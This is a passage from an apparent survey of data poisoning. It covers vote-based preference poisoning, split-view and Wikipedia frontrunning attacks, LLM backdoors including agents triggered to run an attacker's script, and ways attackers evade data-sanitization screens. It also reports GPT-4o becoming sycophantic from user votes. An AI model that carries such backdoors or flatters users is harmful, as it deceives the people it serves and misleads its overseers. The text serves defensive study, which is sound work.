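Models commonly rescale each internal feature using its average over the current batch. Suppose a detector subtracts the batch average from one feature and raises an alarm if the result is above 1. An input with the value 1.2 triggers the alarm in a batch of 200 whose average is 0. If an attacker supplies ten of the 200 inputs and gives each the value 5, the average rises to 0.25. The same unaltered input now scores 0.95 and passes. Real models rescale many features at once, and an attacker has to find actual inputs that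 move them in the right direction.

Other methods change the model's weights to make it more confident in its current predictions. Like pseudo-labels, they also make the model more confident in its mistakes. The damage carries over to later batches unless the operator resets the weights after each one.

Early attacks of this kind often assumed that the attacker knew the model's current state or saw the other users' inputs. The 2024 study of adversarial risk in test-time adaptation mentioned earlier dropped both assumptions and found the adaptive methods more robust than previous work had suggested. The arithmetic above also assumes that the attacker knows roughly which features matter and what else is in the batch.

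### Votes on a chatbot's answers

Companies that run chatbots collect user votes on answers, often as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They can use the votes for preference tuning, a training stage that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. A vote is a weak label because it shows whether a user liked an answer, not whether the answer was correct.

Several groups had already studied poisoned preferences by 2024, including Baumgärtner and colleagues in *Best-of-Venom* and Fu and colleagues in *PoisonBench*. The attackers in these studies typically write both the question and the answers being compared. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an ordinary user who can write a prompt and vote but can't write the answer. The user therefore has to get the model to produce a false statement before voting for it.

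In the attack by Hillel and colleagues, the attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. The random choice matters because the attacker can't reward an answer that the model never gives, and a vote for an answer that it always gives teaches it little. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, so the prompt also works on a much stronger model than the ones they trained.

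The main experiments used a tuning method called KTO, which minimises the average of

1 − σ(fβ[r(x, y) − z₀]).

Here f is +1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote on answer y to prompt x, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The quantity r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under a reference model, z₀ measures the overall change in the model's answers, and β is a constant. After an upvote, training lowers the loss by making the answer more likely. The attacker hopes that the answer also becomes more likely when nobody asks for a random choice.

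Hillel and colleagues simulated a feedback log of 2,000 votes, 200 of them poisoned, and used it to tune Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. They tested whether the votes could make the model treat an invented animal called a "wag" as real. On two-option questions, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before tuning and 51% after, or 65% if the poisoned prompts also contained the question itself. The rate reached 97% when the attacker could insert any answer directly into the data. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

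Results for other kinds of answer were mixed. For false financial news, the model chose the false option 81% of the time, up from 34%. The rate was still 73% when 100 poisoned votes were mixed with 10,000 honest ones, because the honest votes were mostly about other subjects and didn't contradict the poisoned ones. The number of poisoned votes was therefore a better guide to the attack's success than their share of the data, as in the earlier work on language-model backdoors.

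But most users ask open questions, with no options to choose from. On these, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news, with up to 5,000 votes and up to 40% of them poisoned. Even in a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 votes, only 16% of open answers contained the false claim. The attack worked much better on code. With 200 poisoned votes, 60% of the programs the model wrote left out a security check on web connections. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it already does than to replace what it knows.

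A second tuning method, DPO, gave much weaker results than KTO, at 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the two sets of results comparable. The experiments are convincing evidence that votes alone can change what a small model writes. They don't show that one user could do the same to a commercial chatbot, whose operator may filter the votes, combine them with other signals or cap each account's influence.

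Votes can distort a commercial model even without an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had contributed by weakening another signal that had kept this behaviour in check. Many honest users shared a mild preference for agreeable answers, so the votes were biased without any coordination, and collecting more of them wouldn't have averaged out the bias.

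### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Some products collect feedback without asking for it. The code editor Cursor, for example, suggests the user's next edit and records whether the user accepts it. In 2025 the company said it was retraining its suggestion model on these signals and releasing new versions several times a day. That leaves little time to check the labels before the next version is trained on them.

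An example shows how an attacker might exploit this kind of training. Suppose a model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, its average score is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time. Say honest users accept a certain insecure line of code 20% of the time. It scores −0.05 on average, and the model learns not to suggest it. If an attacker's accounts receive 10% of these suggestions and accept every one, the acceptance rate rises to 28%, the average score becomes positive, and the model learns to show the line to everyone.

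The attacker needs just over 6% of the responses to change this decision. If honest users had accepted the line only 2% of the time, the attacker would need more than 23%. The attack therefore requires the smallest share of responses when the bad code already looks nearly acceptable. These percentages cover only the responses to one suggestion, so a few accounts might be enough for a rarely used programming library.

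An operator could make the signal harder to fake by checking a week later whether the accepted code is still in the program. Honest users might have removed some of the insecure lines by then, but the attacker can leave theirs in place. The delay also means the operator can no longer retrain several times a day on complete labels.

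## Data from sources the trainer does not control

Someone who fakes votes or user reports corrupts the labels of examples that other people wrote. When an operator also takes the examples from outsiders, those outsiders choose the content too, and some can change it after the operator has checked it.

### Four tests of a source

Four questions help an operator judge how far to trust a source of training data:

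1. Can anyone contribute, or only people the operator has admitted?
2. Does each contributor have a stable identity, so that the operator can trace, limit and exclude them?
3. Can the content change after someone has reviewed it?
4. Does any contributor gain from what the model learns?

The table shows how they apply to four sources. The sensor network is an invented example in which a city measures air quality with sensors on factory roofs.

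| Source | Open to anyone? | Stable identity? | Can change after review? | Stake in the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | No | Yes, each sensor signs its readings | Yes, a factory can cover its sensor | Yes, high readings may lead to fines |
| Public wiki | Yes | Weak, since new accounts are free | Yes, at any minute | Sometimes, as when a firm edits its own article |
| Web crawl | Yes | Weak, since domains change owners | Yes, at any minute | Often, as with advertisers and governments |
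| Chatbot conversations | Yes | Weak, since one person can open many accounts | No, once the operator has stored them | Sometimes, as when a seller wants recommendations |

These questions don't measure accuracy. A wiki may be more accurate than the sensors and still be easier to poison. A good answer to one question also doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. The city can use signatures to confirm which sensor sent each reading, but not to rule out that someone put a bag over the sensor after the inspector left.

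### Images that change after the dataset is published

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each image. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing the images, so everyone who trains on the dataset downloads them again. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the image at an address after the maintainer has seen it and before a trainer downloads it. They call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the trainer see different images at the same address.

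An attacker can replace images without breaking into any website. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying for them, and the next buyer can put any image at the old addresses. The captions stay the same, so the attacker controls only the images.

Carlini and colleagues counted the images on expired domains in 2022 and calculated how many an attacker could control by buying the cheapest domains. The last two columns are minimum estimates.

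| Dataset | Year | Images on expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by buying lapsed domains for $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. An attacker could have gained control of 0.1% of COYO-700M for less than $1,000 on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

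To find out whether anyone still downloaded the images on these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets. They recorded the requests and answered each one with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and they counted more than 800 downloads in six months.

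"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a test on a separate copy of LAION-400M in which 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, were replaced. The images were on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60% of cases. In a second test, poisoned data made a safety filter classify a chosen image as sexually explicit more than 90% of the time.

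Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had already used the attack. In CC-3M, they found one domain whose owner and images had both changed, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found no suspicious domains in LAION-400M, but they no longer had the original images for comparison and inspected only a sample of the domains by hand.

They propose that the maintainer publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the file changes. The downloader then discards any image whose hash doesn't match. By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the datasets had published hashes, and the most popular download program could check them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

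Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Most of the others had probably just been resized or saved in another format. Requiring an exact match would have discarded 62% of the available images. Fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

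### Edits timed to a snapshot

A wiki's editors can undo a malicious change, often within minutes. But Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so people who build training sets use the snapshots it publishes regularly. In the second attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, frontrunning, the attacker edits an article just before the snapshot program copies it. The change stays in the snapshot even if editors soon revert it on the live site.

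At the time of the study, work on the English snapshot started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each copying its articles in numerical order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore predict the copying time of article i from the previous snapshot:

t_i ≈ t_0 + (t_i,prev − t_0,prev)

Here t_0 is the start of the new snapshot, and "prev" marks the corresponding times in the previous one. Most predictions were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by up to about half an hour. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early may be reverted first. About 32% of reverted edits had lasted more than an hour.

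The researchers estimate from these figures that 6.5% of malicious edits would enter the snapshot. The attack would be easier in 22 of the 35 other languages they checked, and the rate reached 25% in one. They calculated these rates from edit records and changed no articles. They made cautious assumptions about timing but ignored account bans and limits on the number of edits, which would stop anyone from attacking the whole encyclopedia.

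Carlini and colleagues suggest copying the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when a particular article will be copied. They also suggest holding back each snapshot while trusted editors make corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out.

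Wikipedia also makes up less of some newer training sets. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set drawn mostly from web crawls.

### Why collecting again reopens the opportunity

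A hash protects content that somebody has already reviewed. An operator who retrains to keep a model current wants new content, which has no earlier version to match. If the operator downloads a page again and checks it against its old hash, every legitimate update fails, but accepting the update gives the page's current owner another chance to poison it.

Repeated collection also helps an attacker whose individual attempts usually fail. Suppose a timed edit to one Wikipedia article has a 6.5% chance of entering a snapshot, and the attacker tries again for each of the year's 24 snapshots. If the attempts are independent and nobody bans the attacker, the chance of succeeding at least once is

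1 − (1 − 0.065)²⁴ ≈ 80%.

Someone who owns a domain doesn't have to get the timing right, since every later download collects whatever they put there.

How long poison stays in the training data depends on whether the operator keeps training on old snapshots. If the operator uses only the newest snapshot, a malicious edit that has been reverted drops out at the next collection. Otherwise, it stays in the training data as part of the older snapshots.

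General web crawls are harder to protect than Wikipedia because they have no reviewed original and no editor to reverse bad changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a claim or caption only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, which is easier for an organisation that already runs hundreds of them.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

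In a training set of billions of pages, 0.01% is hundreds of thousands of pages. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners, reports as its main finding that attackers need only a near-constant number of documents, however large the training set is.

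The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input.

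The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, or how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of 50 was enough to make the output visibly less coherent. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

The table shows how far this is from poisoning a fixed share of the training data. Its last column scales up the smallest model's 250 poisoned documents in proportion to each model's training data.

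| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed if share decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 833 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,917 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,417 |

A simple model suggests when to expect each pattern. Suppose every poisoned document strengthens a learned association by g, and every training step erases a fraction ρ of whatever strength it has. If N poisoned documents are spread evenly over T steps, the final strength is about

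gN (1 − e^(−ρT)) / (ρT).

When clean training erases very little, ρT is small and the formula reduces to gN, so only the poison count matters. A backdoor is close to this case because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. When clean training erases a lot, the formula approaches gN/(ρT), which depends on the ratio of poison to training data. A false claim about a much-discussed subject is closer to this case because many clean documents contradict it. The real process is less smooth than the formula, since 100 poisoned documents had no effect and the gibberish appeared abruptly once a model had seen enough poisoned documents.

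Training on clean data erases some of the backdoor. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack's success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

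The larger models in the main experiment were also trained on more clean data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, but more clean data may weaken a backdoor, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. The researchers separated them by training the smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, which covers only a fourfold range. Their fine-tuning tests are better evidence. They kept the model the same and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples still mattered most.

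In its summary, Anthropic calls the gibberish a low-stakes behaviour and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem to, because their main difficulty is getting any document into the training set.

### A harder behaviour needs more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), including two researchers from the 2025 study, tried a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All later training used clean data. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's website whenever it encountered a trigger.

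Poisoning 0.1% of the text was enough for the attack to work. In the first of two versions, the trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of such prompts, and in 51% of individual attempts. In the second version, the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The command ran at least once in 32 attempts on only 10.5% of those prompts.

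The form of the poison mattered a great deal. Imitation conversations in which an assistant ran the command achieved 3% with the file paths. The 93% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training replaces a habitual response more easily than it replaces a belief about what a situation requires.

But the attack failed completely with 250 documents. The table gives the results after all the clean training, again over 32 attempts per prompt. The first row covers both triggers, and the other rows cover the rare string.

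| Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Model and training tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0003% or less | Five runs, all three sizes | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 4 billion, 100 billion | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6 billion, 15 billion | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.025% | 1.7 billion, 40 billion | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 4 billion, 100 billion | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 4 billion, 100 billion | 10.5% |

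Neither the count nor the share explains these figures. Three models trained with the same 50,000 documents range from 0.6% to 20.8%, and the highest rate isn't at the highest share. Much of this variation may be noise, because only the last row averages several runs, and those ranged from 4% to 20%. The documents were also shorter than in the 2025 study, at about 200 tokens compared with 1,680, but 2,500 of them contain more text than that study's 250 and still led the model to produce the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The near-constant count therefore applies to a simple backdoor measured before any further training, and an operator can't use 250 documents as a general safety threshold.

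Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison, but in experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poison. Clean instruction tuning reduced this to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the shift after tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

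Differences between the two attacks could explain this. Clean data can easily change how a model compares two well-known carmakers, but it almost never affects an invented rule about file paths. The experiments also used different models and different clean training, so they don't show which result would hold for a much larger commercial model.

### From a web page to a training set

Graf and colleagues also estimated how often text that an outsider adds to someone else's web page would reach a training set. They studied public comments, and did so without posting any. They took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for language models. They then replaced real comments with short poisoned ones on their own copies and ran these through the filters used to build Dolma 3. The chance of inclusion is the product of three steps:

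3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The factors are the share of pages with comments, the share of comments that survive conversion to plain text, and the share of the remaining pages that pass the filters. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents. An attacker who tries only pages with comments would need roughly 6,300, because the chance per page is then the product of the last two factors, 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 4%. Poisoning 250 Wikipedia articles would take about 3,850 timed edits at the average success rate of 6.5%.

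These totals are probably too low for a real attack. They hold only if every site accepts the comment and the crawler later returns to the page. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less text than the 250 documents of the 2025 study. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text before training, which in one test removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. At the same 4% rate, the harder backdoor, which took about 500,000 documents, would need more than 12 million comments.

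Graf and colleagues found that an attacker can't use advertisements on other people's pages to get text into Common Crawl. A browser loads the advertisements by running a program in the page, but Common Crawl stores the page without running the program, so the archive doesn't include the advertisements' text.

### Evidence from real campaigns

An outsider can influence a deployed system's answers through retrieval as well as training. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so they may repeat false claims from a page that was in no training set. The operator can stop this by blocking the site, but blocking doesn't help if training on the page has already changed the model's weights. Reports of "AI poisoning" often don't distinguish between retrieval and training.

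The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pages, almost certainly to influence chatbots, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Earlier investigations had shown that the network's pages turn up in chatbots' web searches. DFRLab looked for evidence on training as well, and found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in the same one, they would make up 0.002% of it.

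The pages' presence in the archive doesn't mean that a developer trained on them. To test whether a model had been trained on a particular text, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the first sentence of a known article and checked whether it could continue the article word for word. This test couldn't work for Pravda because most of its pages are newer than the model's training data. It is therefore plausible but unproven that Pravda has affected training.

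The same test did succeed with an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023, and the model reproduced it almost exactly. This is good evidence that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model repeats the claim when someone asks an ordinary question. The model couldn't reproduce articles from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The developer may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them.

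DFRLab writes that propaganda has already compromised training data, and cites the 250-document result to show how few documents are needed. But those documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. Changing a model's output about the war in Ukraine is a different task, because the training data also contain a great deal of honest reporting on the war.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the oldest and most famous case, posted offensive messages in 2016, but it is less clear whether training caused them. Users could tell Tay to repeat their words, which accounts for some of the worst posts and requires no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but gave no technical details in its public explanation. The case shows that strangers can quickly make a chatbot say offensive things in public, but it is weak evidence that they retrained Tay.

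The Gmail campaigns described earlier are a better documented attempt to influence training, since Google itself reported them.

The Poison Fountain campaign, launched in January 2026, aims to damage AI models as a protest. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people who work in AI development started it to draw attention to the systems' weaknesses. They ask website owners to link to pages of deliberately false information, hoping that crawlers will collect the pages for training. The launch is evidence of intent, but not of any effect on training or retrieval.

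Protesters who want to make a model worse in general have a harder task than someone planting a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured this kind of damage as the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly follows

Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where ε is the poison share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. General damage therefore depends on the share, and a few hundred pages would have almost no effect on a large model. Even a share of 0.1% of one monthly crawl would take 2 million pages, and more if the developer's filters removed some of them. The campaign also has to publicise its links to recruit website owners, which makes it easier for developers to find and exclude the pages. False pages about an obscure subject could have more effect, because there may be few honest pages to contradict them.

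## Screening data before training, and how screening is beaten

An operator who can't stop strangers from contributing data can still examine each example before training and remove suspicious ones, which is called data sanitization. Every such screen relies on a sign that separates poison from honest data, such as lower model accuracy or an unusual appearance, and an attacker who knows the sign can try to avoid it.

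### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a screen called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) alongside their attacks on SpamBayes. It tests each candidate message as follows:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing pool of mail, half of them spam.
2. Train one small filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
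3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws, average the results, and reject the candidate if it does too much harm.

Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. On average, every dictionary message caused the small filter to lose at least 6.8 of about 25 legitimate test messages, while no ordinary spam message caused it to lose more than 4.4. A threshold between those values caught all the attack mail without a false alarm. They call the experiment preliminary.

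RONI couldn't distinguish focused attack mail from ordinary spam because its test messages come from mail that has already arrived, and a focused attack targets one future message, such as a rival's bid.

The training sets are small enough to make a single message's effect visible, since the candidate makes up about 5% of the 21 messages. But testing one example at a time may miss poison that takes many examples to work, like the 50 blended images that Shafahi and colleagues needed to fool a fully retrained network.

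RONI has two further problems on a stream. First, the pool it samples from may already contain poison. If 5% of the pool is dictionary mail, 64% of random 20-message training sets include at least one such message, and adding another to those sets does little extra harm. An operator can avoid this by sampling from a trusted set. Second, RONI can reject correct data when there is real drift. Once the news reader in the earlier example has bought a house, correct new labels lower the model's accuracy on last month's articles, so RONI would reject the examples needed to update the model.

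How long screening takes depends on the learner. Screening 10,000 messages takes at least 50,000 small training runs, which is manageable for a filter that only counts words. With a learner that needs one minute per run, screening would take a single machine about five weeks.

Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping all the mail and adjusting the filter's thresholds instead. They trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds for "spam" and "ham" (legitimate mail). Under a dictionary attack, the filter no longer marked ham as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack mail made up only 1% of the training set.

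### Removing outliers

Removing examples that look unlike the rest takes less computation. The dictionary attack is easy to detect this way. If each word is one coordinate, a message with 290 different words lies about 17 units from an empty message, and one with 90,000 lies 300 units away.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five screens of this kind. Each one scores every example by how unusual it is and removes the highest-scoring 5% of each class, and the model then trains on the rest.

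| Screen | What it removes | How poison can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Examples far from the average of their class | The attacker places each example just inside the limit |
| Slab | Examples far from their class average, measured only along the line joining the two averages | As above |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The model learns to fit a group of similar poisoned examples |
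| Singular-value decomposition (SVD) | Examples outside the few directions that account for most of the data | A large enough group adds a direction of its own |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Near-copies are each other's neighbours |

The last three screens adjust easily to a small group of examples, so the attacker puts the poison in tight clusters. Six near-identical messages unlike all other mail can still pass the nearest-neighbour screen, because each has five close neighbours.

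Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poisoned examples need not weaken the attack, even though the attacker can no longer spread them to wherever they do the most damage. The proof applies to a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression when the screen allows a fixed, convex region for each class, so that any point between two allowed points is also allowed. The attacker can then replace any set of poisoned examples with copies of just two, one per class, and the learner ends up with the same model. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can get around this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

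Distance and slab screens are harder to fool with clusters, because a small share of poison barely moves a class average. That stability also lets the attacker predict which examples will pass. The attacker then solves the two-level problem described earlier, with the screen's limits as extra constraints. In one of the paper's shortcuts, the attacker first chooses a model that fits its training data well but makes many mistakes on future inputs, then looks for poison that leads the learner to that model. This poison can have a low loss once the model has trained on it, so a loss screen can miss it.

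The attacks added 3% poison, which in the Enron test meant adding about 124 messages to 4,137. The screens could in principle have removed all of the poison and more, yet error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. The screens stopped every older attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so a defence that stops published attacks may still fail against one designed to beat it.

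Among other advantages, the attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the learning procedure. The classifiers were linear, and the text examples were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sentence a person would write. A human reader might therefore have rejected messages that all five screens accepted, if there were few enough to read.

Retraining weakens these screens further. A distance screen that updates its class averages each week works much like Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector, so an attacker can shift it in small steps. The nearest-neighbour screen can remove honest messages and keep an attacker's. It may remove the first grant message from a new foundation because that message has no close neighbours, whereas a fraudster can send six similar messages at once so that each has close neighbours.

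### Catching most of the poison

Screens for neural networks can use the network's internal features instead of the raw input. Activation clustering divides each class into groups by those features and looks for a suspicious group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the examples furthest along it.

A backdoor may still work after most of the poisoned data is removed. In a comparison in *DataElixir* (2023), spectral signatures removed 80% of BadNets images from CIFAR-10, but the backdoor still worked 98% of the time. Against a trigger blended into the whole image, the same method removed 98% of the poisoned images, but the backdoor still worked 57% of the time. Activation clustering removed 49% of BadNets images and 49% of clean ones, no better than removing images at random. These figures come from researchers promoting a rival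 defence, who had less reason to tune the older methods.

An attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned examples to survive screening can send more of them. If the attack needs 250 documents, as in the 2025 language-model study, the attacker has to send 5,000 to get past a screen that catches 95% of them, and 25,000 if the screen catches 99%. An imperfect screen can still help, because sending that many documents may be expensive or conspicuous.

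Clean-label poison can be even harder to detect. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that spectral signatures couldn't detect any of its clean-label examples, because the examples had no unusual scores.

### Removing poison during training

Other methods start only after the network has begun to learn. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) proposed one called EPIC in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*. It looks at each example's gradient, the change that the example would make to the model.

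To make the model misclassify a target image, training on the poisoned images has to change the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target with the false label would. Small alterations achieve this for only some images. In one set of 500 poisoned images for a network trained from scratch, 8% were responsible for the attack's success. These images started as different pictures and were altered in different ways, so early in training their gradients differed from each other and from those of other images in their class.

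EPIC trains normally for a while. Then, every few passes through the data, it picks a set of central examples in each class, assigns every other example to the central example with the most similar gradient, and drops any central example with no others assigned to it. The number of central examples controls how strict the screen is. The table shows the results against gradient matching, the clean-label attack by Geiping and colleagues, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

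| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% |
| EPIC, central examples 10% of the data | 2.3% | 92.50% |
| EPIC, 20% | 1.0% | 89.71% |
| EPIC, 30% | 0.7% | 87.05% |

EPIC did better when the operator retrained only the last layer. In that setting, it reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target's features with poison, from 86% to 1% without reducing accuracy. It was less effective against a hidden-trigger backdoor called Sleeper Agent, whose success fell from 79% to 12% while accuracy dropped by 6 points.

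EPIC performed much worse in later tests. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) tested it against gradient matching, Bullseye Polytope and Narcissus, a newer backdoor attack. With EPIC in place, the attacks succeeded 10% to 42% of the time, and accuracy fell as low as 82%. This comparison again comes from a paper proposing a rival defense, and it used existing attacks rather than ones designed to defeat EPIC.

The obvious attack on EPIC would use poison whose gradients form clusters, much as Koh and colleagues clustered their examples. Yang and colleagues recognised this but didn't test it. They expected that keeping the gradients similar throughout training would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, and they left the careful choice of starting images to future work. The low attack success rates against EPIC therefore come from attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

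### What strict screening does to honest novelty

In the table above, each stricter setting of EPIC reduced attack success by about one point and accuracy by more than two. Accuracy can fall much further on rare kinds of input. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Like Oil and Water* when they applied EPIC to photographs of faces. The classifier had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were the rarest group.

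EPIC removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed most of the rarest clean images, at a similar rate. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers stopped EPIC from removing images of under-represented groups. Overall accuracy was 94% either way, so an operator who checked only that figure would have missed the loss. The drop was smaller in three tests on photographs of birds, at 3 to 7 points, and some of those differences are within the variation between runs.

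An operator could instead give unusual examples more weight, to help the model learn rare groups. One method, Just Train Twice, trains one model, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first misclassified. In the face data, the method repeated 97% of the images of blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisoned images out of the repeated set.

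Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poison with flipped labels is very likely to have a higher loss than honest minority examples. This makes it dangerous to repeat high-loss examples. The higher loss would help a screen that removes such examples, but a more careful attacker can give poison a low loss, as the Enron attacks did.

These experiments used fixed datasets, but a new kind of honest input starts out as a minority too. Suppose a university receives 10,000 messages a week, 200 of them from the new grant foundation, and its distance screen removes the 500 most unusual. If all 200 are among them, the filter learns nothing about grant mail, which looks just as unusual the following week. This can continue indefinitely unless the university changes the screen or the foundation sends more than 500 messages in a week. Korycki and Krawczyk's drift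 detector, which limits the influence of examples with unusually large errors, has a milder form of this problem.

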